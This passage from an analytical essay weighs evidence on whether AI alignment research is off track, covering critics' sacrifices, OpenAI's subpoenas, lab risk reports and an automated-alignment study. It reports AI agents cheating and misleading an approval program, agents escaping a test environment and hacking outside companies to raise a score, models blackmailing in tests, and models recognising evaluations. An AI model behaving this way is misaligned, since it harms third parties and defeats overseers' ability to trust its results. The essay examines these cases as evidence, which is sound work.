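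The two men didn't go on hunger strike for a salary. But the strike doesn't show that they weren't seeking attention, since attracting attention is the whole purpose of a hunger strike. They would say they wanted it for the cause, not for themselves. An outsider can't easily tell these motives apart, although someone who wanted only fame could surely find a less painful way to get it.

Their demands were also closer to calls for a halt than to a claim about research. Someone might go on hunger strike outside an AI company because he thinks its products are harming society now, and Reichstadter mentioned harm that had already happened as well as an emergency. The strikes show that both men took the danger extremely seriously, but they show very little about how well either man understood alignment research.

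### OpenAI's subpoenas

Some of the burdens on critics come from the companies themselves. On 19 August 2025, a man brought legal documents from OpenAI to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. OpenAI demanded to know who had funded the Midas Project, and when and how much each donor had given. It also asked for all the nonprofit's documents about OpenAI's governance and structure, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*.

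*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received similar subpoenas. They included the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, a three-person policy group that had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode's communications about that law.

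OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its defence against Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing the change. He said OpenAI had subpoenaed the other groups because they also seemed to oppose the change and could in theory have Musk's backing. According to The Decoder, Kwon said the aim was to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on how to fit the law with other standards.

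This was the usual charge against AI safety critics, but the company making it could demand documents to test it. The suspicion had some basis for the Future of Life Institute, since Musk had once been a donor. It was very weak for the Midas Project. Johnston pointed out that the group's public tax form showed income of less than $75,000 the year before, and that if Musk was the donor, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

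The requests also went far beyond Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that they might be appropriate between two huge companies but were "really oppressive" for nonprofits. In August the court said it was reconsidering how much evidence OpenAI could seek about Musk's attempt to buy the company, having seen how widely OpenAI was using the permission. On 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any part Meta had played in it, as Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported. (OpenAI later won at trial against Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), but the verdict doesn't settle whether the subpoenas to nonprofits were reasonable.)

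The subpoenas harmed the groups that received them. Every insurer Johnston approached for legal cover turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Calvin's post about his subpoena went viral, and the groups gained public sympathy. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation thought this did not make up for the harm, because people read about the subpoenas instead of what would happen to OpenAI's charitable assets.

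The groups didn't choose to be subpoenaed, so the subpoenas don't show what they believe. They had also attacked OpenAI's restructuring, which someone could oppose while thinking that alignment research was going well. The relevant choice came later, when each group had to decide whether to keep criticising OpenAI, knowing the possible consequences. Anyone who starts a small nonprofit to criticise AI companies today has to expect legal bills, which makes the work less attractive to people who only want an easy income.

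Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, chose to speak up about the subpoenas. He wrote that they did not "seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. Like Hubinger, he criticised his employer without leaving.

### What nonprofit staff could earn elsewhere

Most people who say alignment is off track have never faced a subpoena or a threat to their shares. If they have given anything up, it is usually pay. Yudkowsky's defenders say a new safety researcher at an AI company gets a salary of $310,000 to $460,000, plus shares. If that is right, Soares and Bourgon earned roughly $70,000 to $220,000 less than that salary in 2024 for running MIRI. The Midas Project's entire annual income was less than a quarter of the lowest salary in that range.

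Shares make the gap much wider. Kokotajlo's $1.7 million in shares came from about two years at OpenAI, or roughly $850,000 a year on top of his salary, although some of that was growth in OpenAI's value. Yudkowsky's salary of almost $600,000 is the exception among the nonprofit salaries, but it is still less than the yearly value of Kokotajlo's shares.

The pay gap is a sacrifice only for someone who could get the better-paid job. Engineers at METR often could, since METR competes with AI companies for staff. A campaign writer or an event organiser probably could not, and an AI safety nonprofit may offer some of them the best salary they are likely to get. People also accept lower pay for work they enjoy, colleagues they like and the freedom to publish what they find, so these benefits make up for part of the gap.

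Accepting low pay at a nonprofit is also no evidence that a researcher believes alignment research will come too late, because a colleague who thinks alignment is going fairly well gives up the same money. The low pay is evidence that both of them care about the problem.

### The costs and the gains together

| Who | Cost | Gains | What the case rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Risked about $1.7 million, apparently kept it | Fame, a new organisation | That he left OpenAI to make money from warnings |
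| Hinton | A part-time job at 75 | A huge audience | That he was protecting or promoting Google |
| Coxon | Unvested Anthropic shares, value unknown | Over 115 million views, interviews | That he was talking up Anthropic's share price |
| Hunger strikers | Pain and a risk to their health | News coverage | That they were doing it for a salary |
| Subpoenaed nonprofits | Legal work, loss of access to insurance | Publicity, sympathy | Nothing by itself, because they did not choose the cost |
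| Nonprofit researchers with offers from AI companies | Perhaps $70,000 to $220,000 a year, plus shares | Freedom, like-minded colleagues, standing in the field | That they chose the job with the highest pay |

The last column is mostly about money. Everyone in the table who gave something up also gained some attention and standing, so none of these cases rules out a wish for either. Kokotajlo's case comes closest to ruling it out, because attention frightened him and he had a lot to lose.

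### Sincere people can be wrong

Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgment Day would begin on 21 May 2011. By Spence's conditions, this was a strong signal that he believed the prediction, as he had nothing to gain and most of his savings to lose. He waited in Times Square that day, and the prediction proved false.

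Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, also took a personal risk for an unpopular belief. In 1984 he drank a culture of the bacterium that he thought caused stomach ulcers, and developed stomach inflammation. The inflammation, rather than his courage, was the evidence for his theory. If he had stayed well, the theory would have looked worse even though he had been just as brave.

The example of Anna and Ben gives a rough idea of how much proof of sincerity should move a listener. A listener who can't tell a careful researcher (Anna) from someone who would raise the alarm in almost any case (Ben) should go from 50% to about 61% on hearing that alignment is off track. Suppose half of the Bens are lying and the other half are sincere but biased, and the speaker then makes a sacrifice that no liar would make. She is now twice as likely to be an Anna as a Ben, and the listener should go to about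 65%, four percentage points higher. Knowing that she was an Anna would have taken the listener to 75%, so most of the doubt about her comes from possible bias, which no sacrifice can rule out.

A sacrifice may even add to the bias. In 1959 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills asked some women to go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a deliberately dull discussion group. These women rated the discussion more highly than women who had joined easily, probably because they wanted the embarrassment to have been worthwhile. Someone who has given up most of her wealth over AI risk has a much stronger reason to keep believing in the risk. Kokotajlo seems to have resisted this bias at first, writing that he didn't know whether his sacrifice had been worth it.

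The well-known cases are also very unusual. Most researchers who left AI companies over safety waited until their shares were secure, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. When OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, it released most of its former employees from them, so signing must have been normal. Signing doesn't make those employees insincere, because a believer with children and a mortgage may be unable to risk everything she owns. Several OpenAI staff endorsed Kokotajlo's 2024 open letter anonymously because, he said, they feared retaliation.

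We also can't compare pessimists' sacrifices with those of optimists. A researcher at an AI company who thinks alignment is going well can keep her job and shares with a clear conscience, so she never has occasion to show how much she would give up for her opinion.

A handful of sacrifices is consistent with almost any level of honesty in the field as a whole. Suppose 1,000 people say in public that alignment is off track, and 900 of them don't believe it. If only 5% of the 100 believers made a sacrifice, newspapers would still have five cases to report. There is no reason to think the number of pretenders is anywhere near 900, but the examples of Kokotajlo and Coxon can't rule it out. Their sacrifices are evidence about them and, to a lesser degree, about colleagues who took similar risks. They are not evidence about a fundraiser who has never had to choose between her salary and her opinion.

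Defenders of the pessimists reply that sincerity refutes the worst accusation against them, which is that they invent or inflate the danger because it pays. This is a good reply to that accusation. Wojick's rule that a bigger scare brings in more money can't explain why someone would risk 85% of his family's wealth for the right to give a warning, and Sacks's "propaganda money" doesn't explain why Coxon left two months too early to collect his shares. Anyone who still thinks these people are lying has to name a reward they expected that was larger than what they risked.

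But Andreessen granted that the true believers were sincere. He compared them to a cult, whose members often make sacrifices. To answer him, defenders have to show that the pessimists had good reasons for their beliefs, and Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his shares doesn't show that.

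## Checking the claims without judging motives

Checking whether an AI model followed its instructions in a test doesn't require knowing what motivates Kokotajlo or Yudkowsky. Some claims about alignment do rest on judgement. For those, outsiders can listen to people who had a reason to say the opposite of what they said, or look for studies in which neither side could control the result.

### Warnings from inside the companies

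Employees of AI companies usually gain when the public thinks alignment is going well, so their doubts should count for more than a campaigner's. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported that the signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

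Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. A slowdown would probably reduce their employers' sales and the value of their own shares, so the letter is a statement against their interest.

Signing was fairly low-risk, though. The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and OpenAI publicly supported the idea, so an OpenAI researcher who signed was agreeing with her employer. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the statement in which OpenAI said AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

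Even a selfish company could want what the letter asks for, as long as its competitors had to comply too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. A government that enforced a slowdown on both would raise each company's gain to 3.

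Willison noticed another possible commercial motive. Anthropic had not signed an earlier letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three days after that letter, Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on the output of someone else's. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But a model is hard to slow down once thousands of people have downloaded it, so rules for pacing AI could end up restricting some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

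The letter is also weak evidence about alignment research in particular. It came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Some people may have signed because they feared cyberattacks or thought governments were unprepared, while believing that alignment would be solved in time.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Staying within the limits users set is a basic part of alignment. OpenAI gave up revenue by holding back a finished product.

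OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. After the attack on Hugging Face, another incident could have hurt it more than a late release. A company can also gain from a reputation for building models too powerful to sell, and critics accused OpenAI of seeking that reputation in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2. The decision is also mixed evidence about alignment, because OpenAI could not make its newest model obey reliably, but its tests caught the problem before the public got the model.

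*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as a document for Anthropic's own staff, who would not have been impressed by a scare story. It describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but argues that the main problem lies ahead. An alignment researcher has a career reason to call the problem open, but it would have been easier to tell colleagues that their work was nearly done.

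### Ten failures that AI agents reduced

Anthropic also published some of the best evidence against the pessimists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some alignment research themselves. They chose ten known failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

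For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then read the other agents' results and tried again. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

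The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 85% on a test has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if a method does badly on any one test. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

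According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. The best of roughly 150 attempts will look better than it really is, because some of its success is luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the typical scoring error was 3 points, the luckiest would appear about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by hiding one more test for each failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better in nearly all of the simulated conversations that Petri, an auditing tool, used to provoke bad behaviour.

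The agents also outscored 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to devise a method. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal, because the humans could not see their results and try again. Anthropic's headline figures for deception, 85% for Claude and 20% for humans, make the difference look larger than it was. The 20% is the average of six people's proposals, and Anthropic says in the same article that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

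A monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor would have confirmed fewer cases if the agents had been better at hiding their cheating.

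In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is closer to what the companies eventually hope to do, having each model align a stronger successor. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, the score Sonnet was trying to raise and the score Anthropic reported both came from Petri, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

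Anthropic would benefit from the conclusion that AI can align AI, because its plans depend on something like that being true. Outsiders can check its claims about the ten small models by rerunning the experiment with the public code. But they have to take Anthropic's word for its claims about Opus 4.8, because nobody else has the early version, and for its claim that Sonnet's method was about 15,000 times as efficient as the company's own alignment procedure.

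The choice of failures matters most for judging whether alignment is off track, because all ten already had good tests. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to research that people find hard to judge, and they did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect some harder failures to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, and this is roughly what pessimists mean when they say alignment is off track.

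Chen and colleagues also made a smaller claim in their title. Their work first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized".

Optimists think researchers can measure much more of the problem than the ten failures. *Alignment is not solved* argues that they can already measure progress on supervising models that know more than their supervisors, auditing finished models and keeping untrustworthy models under control. Where no measure exists, they could write a scoring guide, let AI researchers optimise against it and fix any loopholes those researchers find. It adds that people only have to align AI systems good enough to continue the work, not a superintelligence directly. If this argument is right, the results for the ten failures are an early sample of how alignment will go, but they are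 much less informative if the dangerous failures are the ones nobody has thought to measure.

### Anthropic's rating of "low"

Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best results so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. The model was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits people had set for it.

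But "low" was worse than Anthropic's rating in July, when it still described the risk from its most capable public model as very low. Anthropic changed the rating in August because, as it explained on 1 September, recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic still thought its arguments "likely" supported a rating of very low. So within a few weeks, Anthropic's models did better on its main alignment test, but Anthropic became less sure that they were safe.

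The rating comes from a long argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in many situations and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the calculation is:

risk = chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm nobody prevents

Anthropic then argues that at least one of these factors is small in each case. For example, it thinks a widespread hidden problem is very unlikely because its tests would probably have found one. It lists the main ways it could be wrong, including that models may be better than it believes at hiding their abilities and recognising when they are being tested.

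All of this concerns existing models. Someone could accept every step and still think alignment research will come too late for much more capable models. The rating is evidence against the claim that today's AI is already likely to cause a catastrophe, but few pessimists make that claim.

### How pessimists answered

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the argument claim by claim. He thinks alignment is falling behind, so a biased reader in his position should have rejected nearly everything. He didn't. He agreed that current models probably can't do much in secret, that a widespread hidden problem was very unlikely, and that "low" was a better rating than "very low" given how uncertain everyone is. He called the report "a moderately positive update overall", mainly because Anthropic had revealed so much that it could have kept quiet.

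thezvi objected mainly to the claim that Anthropic had considered enough kinds of danger. Anthropic had examined eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself out of the company or sabotaging safety research, and explained why each was unlikely. thezvi replied that ruling out eight dangers one has prepared for is little evidence against a ninth. He would have been more impressed if the eight had been like a hidden test set, made up of dangers Anthropic had not planned for. Chen and colleagues used hidden tests for the same reason.

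Thezvi also questioned whether Anthropic would notice a serious problem. In one evaluation, he wrote, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it looked back through its records after OpenAI's incident. Anyone can check these claims about Anthropic's past performance, whatever they think of his motives.

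Soares objected to how Anthropic defined misalignment. As thezvi summarises it, he pointed out that a model could cause harm without being misaligned in Anthropic's sense, for instance by carelessly setting up a group of other agents that then behaved badly. Anthropic would count the first model's mistake as incompetence. Soares's objection could be a fair correction or a way to keep the problem looking large. Either way, a company that counts only deliberate wrongdoing will find less misalignment.

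Before the good results of August and September, both men had said that results of this kind would not move them much, so they did not invent their doubts to explain the results away. In an online appendix to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a chatbot's friendliness is "not very much evidence" about what it wants, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. *Claude Opus 4.8*, published in thezvi about an earlier Anthropic model, argued that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising, and that the absence of a disaster is only modest reassurance.

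The critics did not change their rules afterwards, but they had said beforehand only what would not count as evidence that alignment was on track. MIRI does not name any result in its strategy papers that would count, and thezvi asked for a hidden test set only after reading the report. The companies have the same weakness. Anthropic changed two of its risk thresholds before the August report, and thezvi expects any company to rewrite a threshold if its model crosses it without causing harm. He would rather companies kept to the limits they set in advance, even if some turned out to be badly chosen.

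### Can anyone test the pessimists' case?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead of evidence. They want a theory of how training shapes AI to predict something about today's models too, not proof that an evil superintelligence exists. If the theory predicts only what superintelligence will do, they say, nobody can test it until it is too late to matter, and they think this problem is fatal to the pessimists' whole approach.

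They compare the pessimists' reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That is possible, since people share food for many reasons, but nobody should believe it without some sign of a plot. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill them.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming or praised Hitler. They say such behavior is to be expected if training gives AI "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all very human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it is less reassuring than they suggest, because a superintelligence with a human blackmailer's motives would still be dangerous.

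They also reject the idea that humanity will have only one try. They argue that there is a large middle range between a harmless AI and one that could defeat everyone. They place Microsoft in that range because nobody can just switch it off, but it can't take over the world either. As AI passes through this range, they say, people will see problems and fix them, as they did with cars and planes. Leike makes a similar argument in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, where he says researchers can improve safeguards "incrementally with our models".

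One reply from pessimists is that their theory predicts what people see now. If a model becomes dangerous only when it is capable enough to succeed, then weaker models should mostly behave well, and fixing their faults doesn't test the attempt that matters. Reasoning about a future machine can be sound before anyone has built it. This is true, but it means that good behaviour today is about equally likely under both theories, so it supports neither.

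The optimists' predictions can't be tested yet either. Barnett and colleagues, for example, predict that what works on today's models will keep working on much more capable ones. If two theories make the same predictions about everything people can observe now, it is unfair to call only one of them untestable. Pessimists are still open to the narrower criticism that someone who can't test a claim shouldn't be nearly certain of it. This criticism applies much more to Yudkowsky's confidence than to Christiano's 50% estimate.

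In another reply, Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison with evolution for much the same reason as Pope. The pessimists answer that developers adjust a network with a simple automatic rule, and that they can change every connection without knowing which changes would produce the right motives. Interpretability research, the study of what a network's connections do, could eventually settle part of this argument without anyone building a superintelligence.

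Events have since tested the more modest version of the pessimists' case. Barnett and colleagues wrote in their essay that the most plausible dangers are those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies to get a better score on a test, a far more serious case of reward hacking than the earlier ones. The attack shows that people cannot yet reliably prevent a failure they have known about for decades. It doesn't confirm the book's main prediction, because the agents weren't trying to kill anyone.

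MIRI deserves little special credit for predicting this kind of failure, because computer scientists knew before MIRI existed that machines exploit badly written rewards. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. This long history also weakens the optimists' case, because nearly thirty years of iteration have not removed the problem.

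"Alignment is off track" is easier to test than "everyone will die". One useful experiment that Chen and colleagues did not run is to repair a model, train it extensively on other tasks and see whether the failures return. An optimist should expect most of the repairs to last, and a pessimist should expect many to fail, especially in more capable models. If both wrote down their estimates first, outsiders could learn something from the result regardless of who paid for the experiment.

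### Bringing the two sides together

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree help design the test of their disagreement. For eight weeks, the two groups read background material, debated online and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds.

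Neither group changed its forecast much. The worried group's median estimate that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would discover before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

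The method still requires people to say in advance what evidence would change their estimates. Suppose a worried forecaster is at 20%, gives that discovery a 25% chance of happening by 2030, and says she would go up to 32% if it happened. She must then go down to 16% if it doesn't, because the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, have to average to her present 20%. If 2030 arrives without the discovery and she is still at 20%, everyone can see that she hasn't kept to her own forecast.

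The study is only indirect evidence about alignment, because its main question was about catastrophe, which also depends on how fast AI improves and what people do with it. The groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about timing.

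The sceptics' record on timing gives some reason for doubt. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. One surprise doesn't discredit a group of forecasters, but this was an error about the speed of progress, and much of the sceptics' confidence depends on judging that speed correctly.

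The study also could not remove every source of bias. Open Philanthropy has funded the institute, and 22 people are too few to represent any wider group. But the sceptics raised their estimate by only 0.02 percentage points after hearing the worried group's arguments for eight weeks. The funding would be a better explanation for the results if the sceptics had been persuaded.

### Grades for the companies

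The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, publishes grades for AI companies in its AI Safety Index. As an advocacy group that wants to restrict these companies, it has an obvious interest in giving them bad marks, so it leaves the grading to outside reviewers. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas from published documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Eight independent experts then graded each company from A to F in each area and gave their reasons.

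| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

Most of these grades concern things like transparency, risk assessment and current harms. The closest area to alignment is "existential safety", which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling the very powerful AI it says it wants to build. No company got more than a D for this in either this edition or the previous one. The reviewers were judging the companies' plans, so the grades support the claim that the companies are trying to build such AI without a convincing plan for controlling it, but they don't show whether somebody will find a solution in time.

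Outside reviewers only partly correct for bias. The institute chooses them, sets the indicators and collects the evidence they read. Its reviewers have included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, one of the groups OpenAI later subpoenaed. A panel that also included Barnett or a few superforecasters might have graded less harshly. The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a company may earn a good score partly by publishing documents.

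Even so, readers can check the index much more easily than a campaigner's opinion, because the institute publishes the evidence and the reviewers' reasons. A company that thinks a D is unfair can point to a plan the reviewers missed.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has the same check against exaggeration as the IPCC's reports. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The report summarises research and does not recommend policies. Its chair, Bengio, also runs a nonprofit that raises money for his own approach to alignment. But he could not easily have pushed his own view through such a large group, and the climate scientists' experience suggests that reports written this way are more likely to understate a danger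 than to exaggerate it.

It does not say whether alignment is on track. It found that safeguards had improved but still failed too often, and that developers could not reliably predict from tests how a model would behave after release. Models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release. It concluded that existing systems were not yet capable enough to escape human control in a lasting way, although the relevant abilities were improving, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely future systems were to do so.

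The report predates both the attack on Hugging Face, which was the worst news of the year, and the experiment on ten alignment failures, which was some of the best. Its finding about tests affects how to read both sides' evidence. If models behave better when they recognise a test, good results like those for Claude Opus 5.5 will look better than they should. A pessimist who relies on this still has to show how often it happens and how much it changes the scores, and researchers can measure both.
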